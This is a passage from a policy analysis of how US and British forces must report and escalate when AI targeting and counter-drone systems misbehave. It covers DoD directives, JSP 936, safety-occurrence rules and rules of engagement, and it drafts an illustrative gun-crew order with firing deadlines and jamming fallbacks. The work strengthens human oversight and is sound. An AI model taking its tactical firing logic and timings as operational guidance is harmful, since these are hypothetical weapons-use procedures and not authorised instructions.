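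It is hard to tell whether the directive slows anything down. Its exemptions already cover the weapons that most obviously need speed, and the waiver covers emergencies. The presidential memorandum identifies no clause of the directive that caused a delay. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell how long the reviews take or what problems they have found.

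Faster fielding makes the missing report more important, because if testers try fewer conditions before a weapon enters service, its crews will discover more of its faults. CSIS itself wants systematic analysis after missions, so that the force learns where autonomous systems fail. The learning it admires in Ukraine depends on somebody recording what the drone did and sending the record to the people who can change the software. Testing in combat could also avoid the senior review that the directive requires before fielding, because the directive does not count testing, exercises or experiments as fielding. An attack on a real enemy looks like operational use, whatever its organisers call it, and a new text should say so.

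A revision would also need to take account of the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to have powers similar to those of a service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target start date of 1 October 2027. The current directive assigns the duties to design, test and monitor weapons to the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command. If the new command develops its own weapons, somebody in it will need a clear duty to monitor them.

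### Whether a new text exists

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive had become public by early December. Vincent's 2 December article on the new command's deadlines doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence because the article is only on a related subject.

The Pentagon may have finished a revised version without releasing it. The April targeting doctrine took effect without public announcement, and Bloomberg found out about it two months later. But claims that the United States has already loosened its rules, such as the headline in Adevărul, need support from the text. A revision would carry an effective date later than 25 January 2023, and readers could compare its exemptions, list of changes that require a new review, waiver and stop-or-ask rule with the clauses above. Until a revision is published, the 2023 directive is the latest text that anyone outside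 the government can check.

Congress may write some of these rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the senior review from a department policy into a legal requirement. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, allow manual control through fail-safe mechanisms, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records would fill the emptiest row of the table. The draft also provides for a central store of incident data. Its provisions closely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Reed is in line to chair the committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026).

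## What American and British personnel must already report

Suppose a model that searches drone video for targets marks a truck as a mobile missile launcher. The operator zooms in, sees a farmer's water tanker with a long pipe on its roof, and rejects the target after about a minute. Nobody is hurt, but the model's engineers would want to know about the mistake because the model may well repeat it when the operator is more tired.

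The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require an operator to report a system that behaves outside tested conditions. But American and British forces have broader rules on reporting war crimes, accidents and harm to civilians. Most of these rules were not written with AI in mind, though some may cover its mistakes anyway.

### The law-of-war programme

The Pentagon's Directive 2311.01 requires service members, civilian employees and contractors who accompany the forces to report possible violations of the law of war. They normally report through the chain of command, though they can also go to the military police, a military lawyer or an inspector general. A commander who learns of a reportable incident must report it up the chain immediately.

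Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's General Counsel, quoted the trigger for reporting in a memo on the law of war. An incident is reportable if the unit's commander, or another responsible official, concludes from credible information that it "potentially involves" a war crime or another violation. The word "potentially" sets a low bar for evidence, but there must still be a possible violation by the people around the model, because a model can't commit one. The operator who rejected the tanker met her legal duty to verify a target before anyone attacks it. Even if she had mistakenly approved it after a reasonable check, an honest mistake would not usually be a violation.

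The directive therefore covers an AI error only when somebody's conduct is also suspect. It would probably apply if a commander knew that the model kept marking tankers as launchers and told crews to strike on its label alone.

The duty to report also depends on an official's judgement. An earlier version of the directive, quoted by the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General, covered any "possible, suspected, or alleged violation" for which there was credible information. The 2020 version specifies that a commander or other official decides whether an incident qualifies. This is a reasonable way to filter out rumours about soldiers, but it works less well for software. Commanders who attribute a bad strike to a glitch may not think it needs reporting, and they seldom know enough about the model to tell a glitch from a pattern that their staff should have noticed.

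Commands have struggled with even this familiar duty. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not included law-of-war reporting in its exercises or updated its reporting processes. This increased the risk that personnel would not report every potential violation. GAO found that Africa Command's policy still used outdated definitions of a reportable incident, so the command might not hear of every allegation. Both commands may have fixed these problems since. But service members already know that war crimes are serious, and a new duty to report odd software behavior would not have that advantage.

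### Mishaps and civilian harm

Instruction 6055.07 covers mishaps, which are unplanned events that injure people, make them ill or damage property. Mishap reports go to the safety organisation of the service concerned. The severity of the injuries and the cost of the damage determine how soon the report is due and how thoroughly the service investigates.

Mishap rules suit AI better than law-of-war rules in one way, because they apply even when nobody has done anything wrong. If a drone's software flies it into a hangar, that is a mishap even if the crew followed every procedure. But the tanker error is not a mishap, because it caused no injury or damage. The services also collect reports of hazards and near misses, through schemes that vary by service and grew mostly out of flying and workplace safety. A pilot is likely to know how to file such a report, but an analyst who looks at drone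 video in an office may never have thought of a wrong label as a safety matter.

A third set of rules, in Instruction 3000.17 of December 2023, covers harm to civilians. When information suggests that an American operation may have killed or injured civilians or damaged their property, the command responsible must assess what happened. The information can come from journalists, aid groups or relatives of the dead, so the process doesn't depend on the operator's willingness to report. The rules apply only after suspected harm, so they wouldn't cover the tanker until somebody had struck it.

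These three documents are department policy, which the Pentagon can change without much notice. The 2020 law-of-war directive and the mishap instruction, issued in 2011 and later amended, are probably still in force because they serve purposes any administration needs. The civilian-harm instruction is more doubtful, since press reports in 2025 said the Pentagon planned to close offices that helped commands carry it out. The instruction could remain in force after the staff who supported it have left, so its formal status alone wouldn't show whether commands still make the assessments.

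### Article 87

Under Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states that have joined must require their commanders to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol, suppress them where necessary, and report them to the competent authorities. A commander who knows that subordinates are going to commit or have committed a breach must act to prevent it or, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

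Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so Article 87 does not bind it as a treaty. American policy gives commanders a similar duty, which narrows the difference between the two countries in practice. Ney wrote that commanders must take appropriate measures within their power to prevent violations, and gave training, investigations and discipline as examples.

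Like the American directive, Article 87 covers breaches, so it doesn't require anyone to report the rejected tanker. It could still affect what happens to such reports, because a commander's duties under it depend on what he knows. If ten operators have told him that the model mistakes tankers for launchers, he can hardly claim ignorance when a crew destroys a tanker that the model labelled a launcher. This should encourage him to act on the reports, though it also gives a nervous commander a reason not to want them.

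### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is the British armed forces' general policy on AI. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that help staff plan operations, and language models used in personnel work. It leaves out search engines and common office tools when the risk from their output is low. It applies to the tanker model, whereas the American directive on autonomous weapons excludes software that only sorts images for an analyst.

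JSP 936 calls the tested conditions the "operational design domain". A project team must define this domain and explain it to the operators and whoever owns the risk. The team must also set limits on the system, which can cover where it works, for how long, or what it may do. It must demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. Once the system is in use, somebody must monitor its surroundings and performance at a rate that suits the context.

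The strongest rule, in JSP 936, covers systems already in service. If one behaves outside "acceptable bounds", which can be ethical as well as technical, the forces must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The American directive has no such fallback for odd behaviour. JSP 936 doesn't specify who decides to withdraw a system, or how soon, and a crew in the middle of an attack may have nothing to replace it with. The document does require any halt to be done safely, which presumably gives such a crew some leeway.

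A single wrong label probably wouldn't count as unacceptable behaviour. JSP 936 accepts that AI can make errors inside its domain, and teams set performance targets with that in mind. Suppose the Ministry accepted the model expecting 2 percent of its target suggestions to be wrong. An operator who sees 20 suggestions in a shift has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one error even if the model is working as expected, so she can learn almost nothing from the tanker about whether the model is operating outside its domain. If the whole unit sees 500 suggestions in a month, about 10 errors would be normal, and 25 would almost never happen by chance. Somebody therefore has to collect the rejections from every shift and count them. The duty to monitor performance implies this, but JSP 936 doesn't explicitly require operators to send them in.

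It is more specific about senior staff. Each major part of the Ministry, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure AI projects have proper checks. The leader of a medium- or high-risk project must tell this officer about the project. Each organisation's board also sends a yearly statement, backed by evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants.

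The level of ethical risk determines who approves a use of AI. The organisation that runs the project can handle minor and moderate risks itself, major ones go to a committee that oversees the whole of defence, and the gravest go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. This duty to escalate applies mainly to plans. Officials rate the risk that remains when the safeguards are "in place and working as intended", and for a targeting model the operator may be the chief safeguard. A rating might assume that she catches 95 percent of the model's wrong suggestions, but officials can check that only if they have a record of what she catches and misses.

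The document also offers some protection against unapproved use, because it requires someone to reassess how people control the system and who is responsible for it when the context of use changes. A sergeant who points an air-defence gun's camera at the road has changed the context, but the reassessment will happen only if someone notices the change.

The forces may not yet be able to do all of this. The cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that can't fully comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The Ministry also promised to review the document at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

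### Near misses and unsafe conditions

Britain's safety rules have the reporting trigger that the American rules lack. The Ministry of Defence's *Accident / Incident Management and Emergency Response* (2026), part of a policy called JSP 815, requires every part of defence to make sure that its people report all safety occurrences. They use an online system called MySafety, or another system where MySafety is unsuitable. Safety occurrences include near misses, unsafe acts and unsafe conditions, so they need not involve harm.

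The detailed rules are in *Safety occurrence reporting and investigation* (2023), a chapter of JSP 375, the Ministry of Defence's health and safety manual. The chapter explains its terms with a cartoon of a heavy load hanging from a crane. The bolt that holds the chains has worked loose, which is an unsafe condition, and two people are walking under the load, which is an unsafe act. If the load falls, it is a near miss if it just misses them, an incident if the load is damaged, and an accident if it lands on them. The Ministry's *JSP 375 review programme and feedback form* lists a newer version of the chapter, dated April 2025, so the current wording may differ slightly.

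The same terms fit the tanker fairly well. A model that mistakes tankers for launchers is comparable to the loose bolt, and an operator who approves its suggestions without looking is comparable to someone walking under the load. If a crew fired at the tanker and missed, that would clearly be a near miss. The operator stopped the error before anyone fired, but the chapter's definition requires only an event with the potential to cause injury, death or damage.

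It is less clear whether the chapter was meant for such a case. It concerns people to whom the Ministry owes a duty of care, and its main reporting rule covers occurrences "relating to Defence personnel, visitors or contractors" who are doing defence work or using defence equipment. That includes the operator but not the farmer. The guidance on reporting deaths is limited to those outside combat, which suggests that the chapter was written for accidents, not targeting mistakes. A cautious reader could therefore report the tanker case as an unsafe condition in defence equipment, while another could decide that targeting is outside the safety office's remit. A sentence in the next edition stating whether the chapter covers such cases would settle the question.

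Flying units must also follow the Military Aviation Authority's *Occurrence Reporting and Management*, which requires everyone the Authority regulates to report all air safety occurrences. If the video came from a British military drone, the crew would be used to this system, but they might not think to use it for a wrong label on a truck, because the label doesn't affect flight safety. The Authority has since proposed changes to the rule.

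How quickly a unit must report depends on what happened. Units must notify the Defence Accident Investigation Branch as soon as possible of deaths, specified injuries and other serious events, including those likely to attract the press. The branch's telephone is staffed day and night. Under the 2026 policy, near-miss reports need only be "timely", so one could arrive after the same model has searched another week of video.

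The Ministry of Defence chapter's minimum list for a report includes the equipment and activity involved, a description, the place and time, and details of any casualties. It doesn't include the software version, the model's label and score, or the input image. An engineer who received only the listed items might learn that a targeting model had misidentified a truck, and where and when it happened. She would need the image to find out why, and by then the unit might have deleted it. The chapter tells commanders to preserve evidence after an occurrence, but its examples are areas, equipment and vehicles.

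### What Britain has put into practice

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the responsible-AI senior officers, gives the best public account of how far JSP 936 has been put into practice. Seventeen organisations had appointed such an officer, including the three services, the nuclear weapons establishment and the civilian Ministry of Defence Police. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The report describes the effort as "at a formative stage", and every organisation said in its statement that a shortage of qualified people was a problem.

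The report describes these senior officers' role as strategic. They are supposed to make sure that routes for escalation exist, while project leaders pass on the more serious risks. The officers don't test, certify or run any AI system, and an operator would not call them to report a problem.

A junior version of the same job is more promising. Some organisations have tried out working-level responsible-AI officers, who pass on guidance, help to manage risks and report AI incidents, much as a unit's safety officer deals with accidents. An operator could describe the tanker to this officer in person, and the officer would know whom to tell about the model. The Ministry of Defence calls the approach a model for success and points out that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, had recommended it. But the Ministry was assessing its own work, and its report doesn't give the number of units with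 such an officer or of incidents reported, so the praise is hard to test. On escalation in general, the report promises only that existing routes "will be reinforced".

### The tanker under both systems

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Must she report the tanker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law-of-war directive | Credible information about a potential violation | Chain of command | Immediately | No |
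| US mishap instruction | Injury, illness or damage | The service's safety organisation | Depends on severity | No, though a service's near-miss scheme may accept it |
| US civilian-harm instruction | Information that an operation may have harmed civilians | The command responsible | Set by the command's procedures | No |
| JSP 936 | Behaviour outside acceptable bounds | Whoever reviews it at the "appropriate level" | None, but the system stays out of use | Only if errors exceed what the Ministry accepted |
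| JSP 375 and JSP 815 | Any near miss, unsafe act or unsafe condition | The organisation's reporting system and safety staff | "Timely", or as soon as possible if serious | Probably |

All three American rules apply only when there is a suspected violation or actual harm. In this case a person did her job properly, so none of them applies. She may still have to report the error under her unit's own procedures or the system's instructions, but these may differ between units. In Britain she probably does have to report it, and a second rule may also apply because of the model's record.

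Good operators make it easy to underestimate the danger of waiting for harm before reporting a fault. Suppose a model wrongly suggests civilian vehicles as targets 100 times a year, about twice a week, and operators reject 95 of the suggestions. Reports triggered by harm can cover only the other five, the first of which comes, on average, after 20 errors, or about ten weeks. If operators reported every rejection, engineers would have about eight examples within the first month, probably enough to notice a pattern, such as most of the vehicles being tankers. If operators reported only one rejection in ten, engineers would have about two examples by the time of the first death.

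### Why people keep quiet

Few organisations get close to complete reporting, especially of near misses. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six Australian hospitals. Nearly all knew their hospital had a reporting system, but they tended to report familiar events with immediate effects, such as falls. Near misses were among the events they were least likely to report.

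The reason they gave most often for not reporting was a lack of feedback, rather than fear. About 58 percent of the doctors and 62 percent of the nurses cited it. Hospitals are not armies, and the reasons people give in a survey may be more flattering than their real ones. Still, the answer fits what happened in Kuwait in 2003, where a Patriot officer reported false tracks every day and the rules did not change. It would have been understandable if he had stopped reporting them after a few weeks.

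Soldiers also have many other forms to fill in. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes officers who routinely certified that they had met requirements when they hadn't, because the Army demanded more than they had time to do. They had come to regard this as normal. If an armed force required a long report for every wrong label, its personnel might also claim to have complied when they hadn't.

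Fear probably discourages reporting most when the person has made a mistake herself. Suppose the operator first approved the tanker as a target, then noticed the pipe and cancelled the strike with four seconds left. This near miss is more valuable to the engineers, because it shows that the model's error can get past a trained person, but she has much more reason not to report it.

Not all of the existing protections help the operator. According to GAO, the Pentagon's law-of-war process protects people from reprisal for reporting allegations, as when a soldier reports his sergeant. An operator who reports her own mistake needs protection from blame. American safety investigators can offer some of that protection after a mishap, because they can promise witnesses confidentiality and commanders may not use those statements to punish anyone. But the tanker case wasn't a mishap, so there may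 never be a safety investigation to offer it.

Civil aviation has developed this idea furthest, under the name "just culture". The Civil Aviation Authority's *Occurrence Reporting for General Aviation* (2023) tells British private pilots that the authority treats people fairly when it reviews their reports and does not punish honest mistakes. The principle does not normally protect gross negligence or deliberate violations.

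The best-known evidence that protection encourages reporting comes from Denmark. In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, states that reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The increase probably came from more reporting rather than more mistakes. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from protection alone. They also don't prove that flying became safer, although people need to know about a problem before they can fix it.

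Britain's JSP 815, in its 2026 edition, makes reporting safety occurrences compulsory (a "must"). Encouraging people to report "without fear of blame" is only a "should", which the Ministry of Defence defines as good practice. An operator could therefore be obliged to report her cancelled strike to a commander who is only encouraged not to hold it against her. The policy does address the problem of feedback, because an organisation can get the top mark for its reporting culture only if its leaders review reports and act on them promptly.

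AI systems can also make reporting depend less on courage. The software can record every target that an operator rejects or cancels, with the image, label and score, and send the record to the engineers automatically. The record would not explain the operator's decision, since she might reject a real launcher because it is parked next to a school. She could pick a reason in two seconds from a short menu with options such as "wrong object" and "civilians nearby". She might still worry that her commander will use the log to compare operators, so the rules should limit who can see her name.

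### The 2024 framework

For about a year and a half, the United States had a rule that came closer to covering the tanker. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, together with a presidential memorandum on AI. The framework applied to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. For uses of AI that could seriously affect safety or rights, agencies had to monitor performance, provide for escalation to senior leaders, and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. They also had to write policies for reporting and investigating misuse.

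Under these rules, an operator could use an official channel without waiting for a suspected war crime or an injury. But the framework addressed misuse at least as much as model errors, and it left details such as who received a report and how quickly largely to each agency. Whether the rejected tanker counted as a reportable incident might have varied by command.

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinded the 2024 memorandum. The framework depended on that memorandum, so its requirements presumably lapsed too, except where an agency had already written them into its own rules. The published text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent requirements, though its classified annex might. Civil laws that require AI developers to report incidents don't impose that duty on military operators.

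The Senate committee's draft defence bill, which provides for a central store of incident data, comes closest to being a public successor. If the bill becomes law, the Pentagon will still have to decide whether a target that an operator correctly rejected counts as an incident.

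## Writing the duty into rules of engagement

The reporting rules for American and British personnel mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. They don't cover whether a gunner may fire at an object her gun can't identify, or whom she has to ask first. Rules of engagement could settle both questions, because they already state who may use force and when a subordinate needs permission.

### What rules of engagement can add

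Suppose the air-base gun detects the paramotor. A technical limit, such as software that blocks fire at any input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, works automatically. Engineers set it, testers check it, and the crew can't change it. A standing procedure tells the crew how to do the same job on every mission, such as which radio channel to use and which form to fill in. The gunner's authority to shoot comes instead from the rules of engagement, which a commander receives for a particular operation and which can change overnight if the threat changes.

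Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, distinguishes rules of engagement from two related documents. Targeting directives restrict what a force may attack and state how it must limit harm to civilians. Tactical directives are orders that apply to the whole force or to certain types of unit or weapon. An army could put a rule for one type of gun in a tactical directive instead of the rules of engagement, and the crew might never notice the difference. Either document would work if it can withhold authority to fire.

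The duty to flag, report and escalate needs a technical limit, a standing procedure and a rule of engagement. Flagging belongs in the technical limit, because software can measure how unusual an input is far faster than a person can. The report to the gun's test team belongs in a standing procedure, because the engineers need the same data from every base and many rules of engagement lapse when the operation ends. The fallback and the deadline for a superior's answer belong in the rules of engagement, because they depend on how likely an attack is at the time.

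Rules of engagement also have practical drawbacks. Military lawyers usually draft them, and lower-ranking soldiers often get only a card with a simplified version, so a duty that takes two pages to explain may never reach the gunner. Vestner, who runs the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that engineers could program the rules into the system so it would not act outside an authorised zone or list of tasks. This would make the rules harder to forget, but changing the orders would then mean changing the system's settings. If a commander cuts the gun's radius from three kilometres to one at noon, somebody must already have tested the gun at that setting.

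### How the duty starts

In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Vestner proposes that rules of engagement could require a system to flag unexpected events and could state when the operator must inform a superior. They could also limit the operator's authority, so that she has to refer a decision up the chain of command. He thinks this would be especially useful in situations for which the system has not been tested, trained or authorised.

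The 2023 version already included the machine's flag and the limit on authority. It didn't include the operator's duty to inform a superior, and it mentioned only unauthorised situations. The additions make the proposal much more useful for unfamiliar conditions. A crew that uses the gun against drones in wet snow has full authorisation, even if nobody tested the gun in snow.

Vestner doesn't draft the rule, so he sets no threshold for what counts as "unexpected", no deadline and no fallback. This fits his view that no single formula suits every military use of AI, but it leaves the hardest choices to the people who write the rules.

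CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) places the initial duty on commanders rather than operators. Its author, Robert Work, was the Pentagon's second-in-command from 2014 to 2017. The last of his seven principles requires commanders to take "appropriate action" if they obtain evidence that a weapon "may be operating in a manner contrary to expected performance". The words "may be" set a low threshold. If a gun expected to follow the nearest drone instead followed another two kilometres away, its commander would have to act, even if the gun had hit nothing and no one had broken the law.

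But a commander can act only on evidence he has, and the seventh principle does not require anyone to bring it to him. It also sets no deadline, and "appropriate action" could mean very little. The Patriot battalion commander in Kuwait who demanded that Raytheon explain the false tracks had arguably done what the principle requires, yet the pilots got no warning. Vestner's proposal would fill part of this gap by obliging the operator to inform her superior, and Work's would then oblige the superior to act.

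### Who may decide

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, deals mainly with decisions that people make before they launch a weapon. Deveraux argues that the debate over whether a human is "in the loop" focuses too much on the last moments of an attack. By then people have designed the weapon, given it a mission and chosen where and when to use it. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to set out exactly what a commander must do before using an autonomous weapon. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, that planning would count as enough human judgement to launch.

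The authority to launch would depend on the weapon and the region. For the most controversial weapons, which search for targets deep in enemy territory, Deveraux suggests giving it to a joint task force or a division, which usually has more than 10,000 soldiers. A brigade, or even a battalion of several hundred, could authorize the launch of less controversial ones. The American armed forces already divide authority in this way for some long-range missiles and scatterable mines. Deveraux warns against reserving every launch decision for the defense secretary or a regional commander, because few units could then use the weapons.

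Before a launch, the staff would complete a checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. The time limit is the most useful item for a weapon that may leave its tested conditions, because a limit of, say, twenty minutes restricts how much the battlefield can change before somebody looks at it again. The staff would also refine the list of permitted targets for each phase of an operation.

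Relying on the plan is a weak safeguard because unfamiliar conditions often appear after launch. A staff might plan carefully for a column of tanks, and the weapon might then find a row of combine harvesters. If the planning has already satisfied the requirement for human judgement, it is unclear who must reconsider when the evidence changes. Work's sixth principle has the same problem, because it treats a deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack as enough judgement for every later step. His seventh principle partly remedies this, provided that someone can still contact the weapon.

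Vestner's Lieber Institute article describes a way to keep some decisions open during an operation. Rules of engagement usually include a letter of authority that states who at each level of command may change which limits. For the air-base gun, the letter might let the base commander reduce the firing radius but require regional headquarters to approve any switch to a mode in which the gun fires unless someone stops it. The gunner would then know which requests her base commander can decide.

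### After something odd happens

Work would require an investigation of any unintended engagement against noncombatants. The possible causes he lists include faulty design, inadequate testing and hacking. The requirement would cover a paramotor pilot shot down by the gun, but not the Tornado's crew, who were combatants, or a pilot who was spared because the gunner ignored the label.

Deveraux argues for a broader rule, under which units must investigate whenever an autonomous weapon doesn't perform as expected. The investigators would need enough technical expertise to find faults in the software, and their findings would go to everyone involved in developing the weapon, training its crews and using it. He suggests a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety. He also thinks some future weapons may be too complex for anyone to fully explain their actions, which would make reports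 and audits after each mission more important.

Deveraux recommends adding autonomous weapons to the "commander's critical information requirements", the list of facts that a staff must bring to the commander's attention without delay. This is one of his smaller suggestions, but it could help the gunner the most. He doesn't specify what the list should contain. If it included "more than three unknown types in an hour", the duty officer would have to tell the base commander when that happened, and the commander would have the evidence that Work's seventh principle depends on.

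### The Political Declaration and the UN draft

International texts let each country decide who must report. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative that is not legally binding, asks states to train users, test systems within well-defined uses and have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems. It also asks states to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't require an operator or a commander to report that behaviour.

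A group of government experts that meets under a UN weapons convention has gone slightly further. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, would require states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. Like the American law-of-war directive, the clause wouldn't cover a wrong label that the gunner rejected. It also places the duty on states without specifying who within them must carry it out. Under a weaker clause, states "should" rather than "must" ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time or that the weapons can neutralise themselves.

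The reporting clause may have changed since then. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer draft from June 2026, and according to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to preserve the July draft's clauses on human control, testing and predictability, but did not mention incident reporting.

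A binding duty is at least two years away. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules at a conference in November 2026, and that countries agreed to "develop" an instrument because some objected to the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) adds that experts have two years to develop the instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

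### A specimen order

The following illustrative order is for an air-base gun with a crew of two, a gunner and a spotter, who approve every target. No armed force has issued it, and none of the proposals contains it. A real commander would need to replace the times with measured ones.

> **ILLUSTRATION: Order for the counter-drone gun crew**
>
> *Permission before firing*
>
> 1. The gunner must get the duty air defence officer's permission before firing if the screen shows "unknown type", if either crew member doubts the label, or if the gun has moved or changed targets for no reason the crew can see.
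> 2. The gunner calls within ten seconds and states the label, what she sees and how many seconds remain before the object arrives. The officer answers "fire", "hold" or "you decide" within thirty seconds. Until he answers, the gun tracks the object and holds fire.
> 3. If the officer has not answered with forty-five seconds left, the spotter sounds the shelter alarm. With twenty seconds left, the gunner decides. She may fire only if the object is heading for the base, a clear camera image shows that it carries no person, and the flight list shows no friendly or civil aircraft on its path.
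> 4. Paragraph 3 also applies if the radio and the field telephone both fail. The officer issues a new flight list every two hours. If the list expires, the crew send for another and hold fire on all objects covered by paragraph 1 until it arrives.
> 5. Nobody may use the gun against anything on the ground without the base commander's written permission. Paragraph 3 does not apply to such use.
>
> *Report afterwards*
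>
> 6. If the gunner fires under paragraph 3, she tells the officer within five minutes, or as soon as communications return.
> 7. By the end of the shift, the crew tell the officer and the gun's test team about every wrong label, every unexplained movement and every shot they held or cancelled, even if nobody was in danger.
> 8. The gun saves the radar track, images, label, score and software version for ninety days. The officer logs each call, his answer and the times.
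> 9. Before the next shift, the officer decides whether the gun may stay in use. He tells every gun crew on the base what he decided and why.

The order specifies all six parts of a complete rule. Paragraphs 1, 5 and 7 set the triggers, and each paragraph names who must act. Requests go to the duty officer, and reports go to him and the test team. Calls, answers and reports have deadlines. The main fallback is to hold fire, and the gun and the officer keep the records. Paragraph 9 also gives the recipient a duty that was missing in Kuwait.

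A gunner may need both to ask permission and to file a report about the same event. If the gun displays "unknown type" and the officer tells her to hold fire on what turns out to be a kite, the decision about firing is settled, but the test team still needs the image. If the gun labels a gull "hostile drone" and she is certain the label is wrong, she has no reason to call the officer and can report the error at the end of the shift.

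The order doesn't help when the system misidentifies a target with high confidence and nobody notices. If the paramotor appears as "hostile drone, 91 percent" and neither crew member looks carefully, paragraph 1 doesn't apply. A commander could require the crew to check the camera image before every shot, but could hardly do so during a mass attack.

### Ninety seconds to arrival, four minutes to an answer

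Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is 2.5 kilometres, or 90 seconds, from the parked aircraft when the screen shows "unknown type". The officer will take four minutes to answer.

| Seconds after the flag | Distance left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 m | The screen shows "unknown type" |
| 10 | 2,220 m | The gunner calls the officer |
| 45 | 1,250 m | The spotter sounds the shelter alarm |
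| 70 | 560 m | The gunner decides |
| 90 | 0 m | The drone arrives if nothing has stopped it |
| 250 | | The officer answers |

If the rule were simply to ask and hold fire, the answer would come 160 seconds after the drone arrived. To get the answer with twenty seconds left to shoot, the crew would have to call when the drone was more than seven kilometres away, over twice the gun's range. Under the specimen order, the gunner uses the minute after her call to examine the camera image. If the image is clear and the other conditions are met, she may fire at 560 metres.

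Even if an officer has only thirty seconds to answer each call, the last of eight crews calling at once could wait four minutes for an answer. A headquarters should therefore measure answering times during a simulated mass attack, since tests during quiet periods would not reveal this delay.

The twenty-second limit is a compromise between the crew's time to fire and the officer's time to answer. If each burst takes five seconds and has an even chance of stopping the drone, four bursts give the crew about a 94 percent chance. Ten seconds would give them 75 percent, and forty more than 99 percent. This assumes the bursts are independent, which is optimistic if the gun aims badly at objects with unfamiliar shapes. But with a longer limit the gunner would have to decide earlier, so the officer would have less time to answer and would be looking at a smaller and less certain image.

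If the object is the paramotor, the camera shows the pilot and the gunner holds fire, however long the officer takes. Fog is a harder case because the gunner may see only a grey blur. She must then hold fire, since the order requires a clear image showing that the object carries no person. An order that allowed her to fire unless she saw a person would permit the shot. The drafter therefore has to decide who bears the risk when the image is unclear. A commander who expects an attack on a foggy night could close the airspace to civil and friendly flights and use the more permissive wording until morning.

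### When an enemy jams communications

Suppose an enemy has jammed the radio and cut the telephone line. The gunner calls and hears nothing. She can't tell whether the officer is thinking or the line is dead, but the order doesn't require her to know. She examines the image and decides with twenty seconds left, as before.

The flight list is more vulnerable. The officer normally knows about a helicopter that left its route ten minutes ago, but the crew have only a list that may be almost two hours old. The list therefore has an expiry time, after which the crew can still fire at drones they recognise but must wait for a new list to arrive by hand before firing at unfamiliar objects. This wait could lead to deaths in a long attack, so the base should be able to deliver a list quickly without radio.

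Jamming may also be a sign that an attack is about to start, but it can disrupt the gun's own radar or the transponders of friendly aircraft, making the labels less reliable. If a loss of communications automatically allowed crews to fire at anything unidentified, an enemy could use jamming to make them shoot at their own side's returning aircraft. If it automatically stopped the guns from firing, jamming would disable the base's defences. The specimen order gives the enemy less to gain from jamming because the test for firing stays the same with or without communications, at least until the flight list runs out.

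A gun with a remote operator needs another rule, because jamming can cut the link between them. Vestner describes the Pentagon's 2012 directive as preventing autonomous weapons from choosing and attacking targets without prior human approval, especially when communications fail. Work's CNAS paper quotes that restriction as applying to semi-autonomous weapons, and his narrower reading fits the wording better. On that reading, the restriction doesn't cover a remote gun that normally fires unless its operator stops it, so that gun needs an explicit fallback for a lost link. Once the operator can't stop it, the gun is no longer supervised in practice, and it may no longer qualify for the exemption from senior review that depends on her supervision.

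### Holding fire or continuing

The choice of fallback depends on how likely the object is to be a threat and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that an unidentified object is an attacker. H is the expected number of deaths if the crew hold fire and it is an attacker, and F is the expected number if they fire and it is harmless. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths when:

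p × H > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + H)

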